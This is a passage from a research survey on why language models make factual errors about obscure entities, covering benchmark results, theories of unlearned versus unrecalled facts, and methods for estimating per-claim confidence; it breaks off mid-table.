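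The Chinese judge, Qwen2.5 7B, may be responsible for much of the difference between the languages. To test the method, the researchers translated claims and evidence from the original FActScore study into Chinese. The automatic score was 53.9%, almost eight points below the human score of 61.7%. This gap is less than half of GPT-5's shortfall on rivers and less than a third of its shortfall on the other two classes, but the judge may make more mistakes with real Chinese pages than with translations of English ones.

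A more serious problem is that adding evidence pages can lower the score of the same answers. When search results were included, GPT-5's precision on bottom-tier disasters fell from 0.39 to 0.15. The researchers suspect that the software ranked irrelevant Chinese passages too high. Shorter pages on Chinese Wikipedia and the models' weaker Chinese knowledge may also lower the scores, but this test can't show how much each contributes.

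### Entities too obscure to test

The entities in RiDiC's bottom tier are far from the most obscure. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. More than half of those pages are stubs, which Wikipedia's editors mark as too short and incomplete. Braslavski and colleagues left out stubs and any page under 200 characters because these offered almost nothing to check answers against. That left at most 4% of the rivers in Wikidata eligible for the test. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem and dropped every entity for which they found no usable web page.

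Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, came closer to covering these entities by letting the model choose its own subjects. They had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects it linked to, and so on until the model had written about a million articles. They sampled articles at each distance from the first one and checked up to ten claims in each against the subject's Wikipedia page, if one existed. The last three columns of the table below cover only subjects with a page.

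| Steps from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Contradicted | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share fell by 38 points, but the contradicted share stayed at 2% or less. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence just doesn't cover everything the model gets right. The first claim goes too far because claims the evidence doesn't mention may also be false, so the error rate at six steps could be anywhere from 1% to 44%. The river length results suggest that it is well above 1%. Every river in that test had a reference length, and GPT-5's errors grew with obscurity. There is little reason to expect GPT-5 mini to do better.

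In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 433 had subjects without a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 reputable websites and found usable evidence for 311 of these subjects. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. The remaining 122 subjects went unchecked. Some may be extremely obscure, and others may not exist.

### Newer models and thinly documented facts

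The strongest model in RiDiC is GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models have probably stored more facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models without search on 1,094 questions about facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. The sources gave two conflicting accounts of each fact, and the researchers checked whether a model had stored one or both.

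On questions about disputed facts, the best models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave an incorrect answer or neither of the two accounts only 2–3% of the time, compared with 81% for the much smaller Qwen3.5 2B. The three larger models gave both accounts on only 50–52% of questions. Knowledge of little-documented facts therefore improves greatly with model size, but even the largest models often give only one version of a disputed fact.

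This doesn't mean they would write an accurate biography of a minor figure. A rare fact can concern a famous entity. For example, one question is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Pan and colleagues also kept only facts they could confirm in authoritative sources, which excludes the least documented ones. And each question required only a single fact, which is easier than writing a long answer.

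### Harder questions

A prompt can ask for rare facts even when its main subject is fairly well known. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,156 such prompts, including one about the football coach Benni McCarthy's first seasons at Cape Town City FC. A language model wrote questions based on Wikipedia titles, and the researchers kept those on which two Llama models had a precision below 60%. Human editors then revised or rejected any that were vague, unanswerable or likely to go out of date. The researchers also selected 421 especially difficult prompts from the edited set.

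Human annotators checked the claims of six leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in 100 sentences per model from each set of prompts. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, was over 90% for most models on the older LongFact and about 85% on the hardest part of FactBench. It was about 75% on FACTORY as a whole and about 60% on its 421 hard prompts.

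Chen and colleagues chose these prompts because they were difficult for GPT and Claude models, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to obscure subjects in general. The figure also includes claims that annotators could neither confirm nor refute.

To test whether the subjects or the detailed questions lowered accuracy, Chen and colleagues broke 100 of the hard prompts into simpler ones, each asking for general information about a single name. Without search, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on these than on the original prompts but still worse than models do on the older sets, so both the subjects and the detailed questions contribute.

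### What search changes

In the FActScore study, which tested long answers, the precision of the search-based system PerplexityAI was half as high for the rarest people as for the most frequent. Studies of short questions before 2023 had found that models with search were about as accurate on rare entities as on common ones. Search would be expected to help most with obscure entities, because it supplies facts the model never stored.

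The system made some of its errors by misusing the pages it found. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, the system said the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's Pitcher of the Year, but he had been Pitcher of the Week.

In WildHallucinations, the effect of search depended on the measure of obscurity. Models with search lost less accuracy than others on names with high perplexity, but Cohere's Command R and Command R+, which could search the web, still did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page than on those with one. Both results could hold if names with high perplexity often belong to entities with many web pages, while entities without a Wikipedia page tend to have fewer good sources of any kind. When Zhao and colleagues switched search off, three of four models made more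 errors, but the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, made fewer.

The researchers also traced the causes of 119 unsupported claims by the two Command R models. In 44% of cases, the model had the right text but wrote something different. Another 28% were mistakes by the evaluator, and in 18% the web pages disagreed, as when one source called the Microsoft researcher Dongmei Zhang an assistant managing director and another called her a deputy one. Only 4% came from fetching the wrong text, so more careful reading could have removed many more of these errors than better search alone.

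All six models in the main FACTORY comparison also received the 20 most relevant passages from a large fixed collection, and precision on the hard prompts was still only about 60%. This single round of retrieval from stored text is much weaker than what current systems do, since they can search the live web repeatedly and open the pages they find.

In OpenAI's tests on biographies, browsing removed most of gpt-5-thinking's errors. The remaining error rate averaged 1.0%, but it could be much higher for obscure people. If all the biographies were equally long and every error were in the biographies of the least-known tenth of people, 10% of the claims in those biographies would be wrong.

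## Why models get obscure entities wrong

A model that gives the wrong birth year for a little-known cyclist may never have learned the right one, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. In either case, it may guess instead of leaving the year out because pretraining rewards plausible dates even when the model has no basis for choosing the right one, or because it misclassifies an unfamiliar name as familiar. All of these explanations can apply to the same answer, but they call for different remedies. For example, more training text helps when the model lacks the fact but does little when the model can't retrieve a fact it has stored.

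### Facts the model never learned

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer to a question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that matches names to database entries.

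A document can mention both names without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. The counts of matching documents therefore overstate how many are relevant, but they still roughly rank facts from well covered to neglected.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered trivia questions more accurately when more documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Its accuracy was about 25% when some ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The fame of the subject alone did not explain this. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy had no correlation with the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer. Obscure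 entities seem to be difficult mainly because each fact about them appears in few documents, so a rarely mentioned fact about a celebrity should be difficult too.

Kandpal and colleagues found that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data, and so did models that received the right paragraph.

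To test whether the documents cause the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full training text and once on a reduced version. To make the reduced version, they took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, which removed about 30% of the text. The model trained on the reduced version did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a small part of the drop.

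Deleting documents made little difference on questions that had few to begin with, because the original model had already done badly on them. The experiment shows that models need documents to learn common facts, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones. A model that can't answer a question may still have stored something from the few documents it saw.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as it had, to match human accuracy. Much smaller models have since done far better than that forecast implied. When a thinly documented fact had two known accounts, Pan and colleagues' best models failed to give either one only 2–3% of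 the time. The two studies asked different questions, but the gap between the forecast and these results is too large for that difference to explain fully.

In the same study, five collections of training text, gathered independently by different groups, had largely the same common and rare facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. This is probably still true, so adding another general collection of web pages mostly adds text about facts that are already well covered.

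### Why pretraining leads to guesses

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that under certain conditions a model has to produce falsehoods even if it learns from perfect data. The proof has five premises:

- The facts are arbitrary, so no rule lets the model work out one it hasn't seen. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, and sums are not.
- The training text contains only true statements, with at most one such fact in each document.
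- False statements far outnumber true ones, and the model has no basis for telling which unseen statements are true.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.
- The model is calibrated. Here, this means that facts it produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. It does not mean that the model's stated confidence is accurate.

A calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of fact statements in its training text that appear exactly once. This follows from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample of text are about birthdays mentioned only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will be about birthdays the sample didn't include. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to birthdays missing from its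 training text. Nothing in that text distinguishes the right dates from the wrong ones, and 364 of every 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer prompts, and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

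Here, N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, E is 364 for birthdays, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With only a million examples, the third term rises to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

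The share s is a fraction of statements, not of people. Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 80 famous people ten times each and those of 200 obscure people once each. Then 200 of the 1,000 statements give a birthday that appears only once, so s is 20%, even though this is true of 200 of the 280 people.

The 200 birthdays serve only to estimate how often a question will concern a birthday that the text never gave. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will get those 200 wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, for example by memorising every birthday in the text and guessing the rest. The unavoidable errors are therefore about facts missing from the training text. Real models make further errors because they also forget facts that appeared in it only once.

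This explanation assumes that the model is calibrated, and pretraining gives a reason to expect that. If a model systematically gave too much probability to its favoured answers, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining should correct the imbalance. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

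### What the theorems leave out

The results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* don't apply to facts that appear several times in training. Most published articles appear in several indexes and reference lists, so the paper finds no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Invented references must have another cause, such as a model having too few parameters to store everything.

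Errors are not inevitable for a model that can abstain. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict text poorly, however, because people who write about a birthday usually know the date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

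Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating simply by being badly calibrated. Within the same mathematical framework, the answer is no. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate, because its training data is all true. A model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates:

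probability of hallucinating ≥ 1 − K/U

In the proof, K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. Each missing statement is equally likely to be true, and at most K of the U are true, so any missing statement that the model might produce is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/U.

By the same reasoning, if a tenth of a model's output is new and K/U is 1/365, about the odds of guessing a birthday, its expected rate of false output is at least 9.97%. More training data doesn't help unless it reduces the share of output that is new. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which outputs are wrong might help, since it gives the model information it lacks in this framework.

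The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays much better than whole biographies. A model that has never read where a Belgian cyclist was born can guess Belgium and will usually be right. The experiments don't test this assumption, because they used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Judges decided whether each new text could pass as a review, not whether it was true. The rate of texts that failed closely followed the rate of new texts, but that is weak evidence about factual errors in large models.

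### Facts the model has stored but cannot produce

When a model answers a question wrongly, the theorems and document counts can't show whether it had stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to find out. They took 10,000 summaries from Wikipedia and had a model pick out facts with a single specific answer that would be hard to guess and wouldn't change over time. After automatic checks, some using Google Search, and a manual review, 2,150 facts remained.

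One fact tested was that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. The two storage tests included the passage leading up to Paterson's name. The four access questions left out that passage; two asked for the bassist and two for the band.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, with and without reasoning. A model counted as having stored a fact if most of its gradable answers were right on at least one of the two storage tests, which it always took without reasoning. It counted as knowing the fact only if most of its answers were right on each of the four questions. The results for six models, in percent, were:

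| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Stored but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

The smallest models fail mostly on facts they haven't stored. Larger models store far more facts and fail mostly on those they have stored but can't recall. The results of Kandpal and colleagues may therefore describe the models of 2022 fairly well but not the best current ones.

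Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had much more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones, even when it had stored them. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The model had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying these rates shows that it recalled about 60% of all the obscure facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If it had stored both kinds of fact at the same 99.5% rate, that 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about three points.

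Models also have more trouble recalling a fact when the question reverses the order in which the article stated it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the article's order, but 74% when asked in reverse. When the models could choose from four answers, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could evidently recognise connections that they couldn't recall unaided.

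### Why reasoning helps

When models with built-in reasoning thought before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, which cut the gap in access between the two from 21 points to 12.5.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only by making a model's answers more varied, which would raise the chance that at least one of eight is right. They measured how consistently each model was right. Models with built-in reasoning were right more consistently when they reasoned, which variety can't explain. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to think step by step, more often got at least one of the eight answers right but less often got nearly all of them right, so variety may be the main benefit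 for them.

Reasoning can also make an answer worse. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied questions that need no step-by-step deduction and found that reasoning let the model give some answers it could hardly ever produce otherwise. Part of the gain comes from the model writing down related facts, which can prompt the answer. If the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose when the researchers favoured lines of reasoning without false statements.

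Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall a fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped with factual questions, although such models don't need it for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning also helped models recall stored facts more reliably. If the main problem with obscure entities is recalling stored facts, this training may help even when it adds no new ones.

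### Is the fact really in the model?

WikiProfile's storage tests give the model about 100 words from the article, which it might use to guess the answer. The passage about Love and Money contains no clue to Bobby Paterson's name, but a missing city or nationality would be easier to guess. The researchers removed guessable answers, but they relied on a model to identify them.

Some of the results suggest that guessing was limited. The strongest models still counted as storing nearly all the facts when the researchers required almost every answer to be right, instead of more than half. The difference in how many facts reasoning recovered also suggests that the tests measure more than guessing, although facts that are easier to guess may also be easier to reason out. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts, but this is weaker evidence because a small model is also bad at guessing, and GPT-5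 could have guessed more. A stronger check would use passages about people whom nobody had written about before the model's training ended, because any correct completion would have to be a guess.

The scoring rules also exaggerate the gap between storage and access. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test and question, it would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller. The scoring rules can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had stored even when both questions followed the order of the article.

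A more serious limit is that every fact comes from the opening summary of a Wikipedia page, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that such facts are relatively prominent. Even the subjects of the least-viewed fifth of these pages are far better documented than entities like the Jeyam Driving School, one of the names in WildHallucinations, or the roughly 90% of rivers in Wikidata that have no English Wikipedia page. The model may well never have learned most of the facts about such obscure entities.

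In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for stored answers inside models without supplying a passage. A language model computes its next token in a series of layers, and researchers can decode the intermediate results. The main tests covered eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model was about to begin a wrong answer, a trained decoder ranked the first token of the right answer above the first tokens of similar wrong answers in 27–31% of cases. A control decoder trained on random labels did so in 10–15%.

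Researchers also found facts that a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not another. Copying the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, made the model choose the correct first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a question about a different fact did so in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of attempts, but guessing from the prompt is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

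In another test, Ruscio and Thompson directly strengthened the correct first token of the answer. This put that token first in 83–92% of failures, but only 31–38% of the full answers were correct. The researchers had to know the answer to make the edit, and the edit worked even when the decoders had found no sign of the answer. The test therefore shows how a model selects a token, but doesn't show that the model had stored the fact.

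### When the model misjudges what it knows

When a model can't produce a fact, it may answer anyway or decline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that affect whether a model answers, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the other entities.

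The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a small number of components from a large learned set. Some components were active almost only when the model reached the end of a known name, and others almost only at the end of an unknown one. The "unknown" signal responded to misspelled or altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". It was also more often active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

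To test whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while a chat model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly every time. Strengthening the "known" signal made it decline slightly less often, and removing the "unknown" signal from the model's parameters made it decline much less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but the model with a stronger "known" signal invented an answer. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

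The "unknown" signal also interfered with finding facts. In Gemma 2, certain parts of the network collect information about an entity by attending to its name. They attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced their attention even to known ones.

These experiments show that such signals can make a model refuse to answer or invent an answer, but not how often they cause ordinary errors. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state at that point. A more direct test would count how many ordinary wrong answers about obscure entities had an active "known" signal.

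A signal about the name also can't show which claims in a biography are wrong. Ilse Marten would count as known under the researchers' rule because six of the model's claims about her are true, but the other four are false. Many obscure people may be familiar enough for the model to answer questions about them, but not to answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate signal for errors in single answers. It distinguished a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

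### Why later claims are less accurate

In a long answer, the model also has to keep adding claims. In their study of answer length, Zhao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in accuracy to the model running out of reliable facts. The invented biography of Marten follows this pattern. One of four claims is false in the first sentence, one of three in the second and two of three in the third. GPT-5 made almost as many claims about obscure rivers as about famous ones, so it probably ran out of reliable facts sooner on the obscure ones and kept writing.

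Earlier errors may also lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues looked for this by measuring whether errors at one point in a biography tended to be followed by errors at set distances later in the text. Such a pattern is hard to interpret by itself, because errors would also cluster in passages about a period of the person's life that the model knew little about, even if no error caused another.

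Other evidence suggests that a shortage of facts isn't the whole explanation. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, models did better when they received the same questions one at a time, even though this gave them no new information. Gekhman and colleagues found that invented facts in a model's reasoning lead to wrong answers. Invented facts may cause errors in a biography the same way, since the model's earlier claims become part of its input as it writes the rest.

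Researchers could separate these causes by correcting Marten's birth year in the first sentence and having the model regenerate the rest. If the later claims became more accurate, the earlier error was partly responsible. If the model still got the year of death wrong, both in the new answer and when asked for it separately, it probably lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

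Researchers disagree most about whether models get obscure facts wrong because they never learned them or because they can't recall them. Kandpal and colleagues measured how much training text covered each fact but tested models only with questions. Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, but couldn't see the commercial models' training data. Combining the two methods on an open model with public training text would avoid both limitations.

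Researchers could train a model on text in which some chosen facts appear in one document, some in ten and some in a thousand, after deleting another set of facts from the text. If obscure facts are hard to learn, the model should score lower on both the storage tests and ordinary questions when a fact appears in fewer documents. If they are mainly hard to recall, only the score on ordinary questions should fall much. The model's results on the deleted facts would show how often it passes the storage tests by guessing. A small model would probably fail to store many rare facts, as Gemma 3 4B did, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes before applying the result to the best current models.

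The theorems about facts seen once don't settle this disagreement, because they set a minimum only for errors about facts that the training text never gave. Most facts in Wikipedia summaries probably appear in the training text more than once, so most of the failures that Calderon and colleagues found are not the unavoidable errors these theorems describe.

It is also unclear what the signals for known and unknown names represent. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity unknown if the model answered every question about it wrongly, but the model might have stored those facts and been unable to retrieve them. The "unknown" signal could then be part of the retrieval problem, since it reduces the network's attention to the name. Researchers could test this by using passages to identify obscure entities whose facts the model has stored, then weakening the "unknown" signal while asking about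 them. If the model began to answer correctly, that would mean the signal had been blocking stored facts, whereas more answers that were mostly wrong would mean it had been preventing guesses.

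## Estimating how sure a model is of each claim

The invented biography of Ilse Marten included a confidence for every claim, but real answers rarely do. Researchers estimate these confidences from four sources: the probabilities of the words in the answer, agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model itself states, and probes of the model's internal activations.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

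Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts claims into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of claims that are right. For N claims:

calibration error = sum over bins of (claims in bin / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Calibration error depends on how the claims are binned. For Marten's ten claims, it is 0.013 with one bin, 0.077 with two equal-width bins and 0.207 with ten. With ten bins, no bin holds more than two claims, so the value is mostly due to chance. A stable estimate requires hundreds of claims, and two estimates are comparable only if they use the same binning method.

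The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The true claim that Marten was born in Ghent, at 0.70, contributes (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. The false birth year, at 0.55, contributes 0.55² ≈ 0.30. The squared differences for the ten claims add up to 1.14, which gives a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.25 for giving every claim a confidence of 0.5.

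AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Marten's six true and four false claims form 24 pairs. The ranking is wrong only for the pair made up of the birth year and the marriage, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Confidences assigned at random would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

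Giving all ten claims a confidence of 0.6 would produce a calibration error of zero, but it wouldn't separate true claims from false ones. The AUROC would be 0.5 and the Brier score 0.24. Confidences can also separate true claims from false ones well but be badly calibrated. Dividing Marten's original confidences by ten leaves the AUROC at 23/24, but the average confidence falls to 0.06, even though 60% of the claims are true, and the Brier score rises to 0.51.

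Pooling claims from many answers can hide a model's failure to distinguish true claims from false ones within each answer. Suppose a model's answer about a famous person contains 20 claims, 19 of them true, and the model gives each a confidence of 0.95. Its answer about an obscure person also contains 20 claims, ten of them true, and it gives each 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 40 claims is 0.78 because it rates the famous person's claims higher. But within each answer the AUROC is 0.5, so a reader can tell from the scores that one person is obscure but not which claims to check. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore measures AUROC both across answers and within them.

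### Word probabilities

The simplest confidence estimate multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that state the claim. If the model writes Marten's birth year as "19" with a probability of 0.95 and then "11" with 0.58, the product is 0.55. Some methods take the average instead, so that claims don't score low just for being long. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation, but it works only if the developer makes the probabilities available.

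These probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. A model that is sure Marten taught might still divide its probability among "worked as a teacher", "taught at a school", "became a schoolmistress" and phrases that mention the marriage first. The probabilities also depend on the text so far, including its errors. Once the biography has given 1911 as the birth year and 1934 as the year of the title, the words "at the age of 23" become very likely, although both dates are wrong.

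In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested how well such probabilities locate errors. They built the HalluEntity dataset from 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that annotators had checked for FActScore, tracing each verdict back to the words it concerned. This gave 18,785 labelled units, 15% of which were wrong, with an average length of 1.6 words. They call these units entities, although they include ordinary words. The table shows how five uncertainty scores performed using probabilities from Llama 3 8B. The last two columns use the threshold that gave each score its best F1.

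| Score | AUROC | Share of flagged units that were wrong | Share of wrong units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Likelihood uses the probability of the chosen token, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens. CCP compares the chosen token only with alternatives that agree with it or contradict it. At its best threshold, CCP did no better than flagging everything. SAR gives more weight to words that change the meaning of the sentence. Focus assigns scores only to keywords, such as names, and raises a word's uncertainty if the model's attention links it to earlier uncertain words.

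Part of Focus's lead comes from how the test is built, because the researchers label neutral words such as "he" and "on" correct and Focus never flags them. On names, where readers most need help, it caught most errors but also flagged many correct names. Likelihood had the weakness that models were less certain about the first words of a sentence, probably because a sentence can start in many ways, even though the share of wrong units rose from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

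HalluEntity also measures how surprising a text is to a model that didn't write it, rather than a model's confidence in its own claims. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, and 17 other models supplied the probabilities. Larger models were seldom much better than smaller ones at detecting hallucinations.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model knows a fact, it should give the same fact when asked again. SelfCheckGPT, introduced in 2023, is a well-known method based on this idea. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use a similar method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They have GPT-4 write five more answers to the same prompt, then count how many contain each claim. If three of five new biographies also say that Marten was born in Ghent, that claim gets a score of 3/5. The method needs only the model's text, so it works with any commercial model.

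A claim can be missing from the other answers simply because they cover different ground. One biography may describe the person's family and the next the person's career. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by asking about each claim directly:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, such as "In what year was Ilse Marten born?"
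3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. A smaller model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, so that "Ghent" and "the city of Ghent" count as the same answer.
5. A program computes the semantic entropy of each question's groups and averages it over the six questions.

If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

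semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln p

Suppose the biography gives the year 1911 and the three new answers are 1911, 1913 and 1909. The three different years have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.04. Entropy ranges from 0 when all four answers match to 1.39 when they all differ, and higher entropy means lower confidence.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. It also ranked them better than asking GPT-4 the same question after showing it the repeated answers. However, when each method discarded the least certain fifth or more of the claims, asking with the repeated answers was slightly more accurate on the rest. The researchers report that most of the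 procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In a test on short questions, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

All this repetition takes a lot of computation. At 18 new answers per claim, Marten's ten claims would need 180, plus the questions and comparisons. Even the simpler counting method takes substantial time. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, used it with four extra biographies for each of 8,541 people. Based on their reported running times, this took about 190 hours on a large graphics processor for each small model they tested, or about 80 seconds per person.

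Repeated answers can also agree on the same error. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and say that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases on 99 trivia questions. All three repeated answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

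### The model's own number

Researchers can prompt a model to state its confidence in each claim as it writes. Alternatively, they can show it the finished claim in a second prompt and ask how likely the claim is to be true, a method known as P(True). Where token probabilities are available, they can also compute P(True) as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". For each claim, stating confidence during writing adds only a few tokens, and P(True) adds one short call.

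In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge claims from their own long answers. The models rejected some of the unsupported claims, but even the most advanced also rejected some supported ones.

The September 2026 study by Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement in models that had no extra training for the task. The results on the trivia questions were:

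| Model | Source of confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three more answers | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
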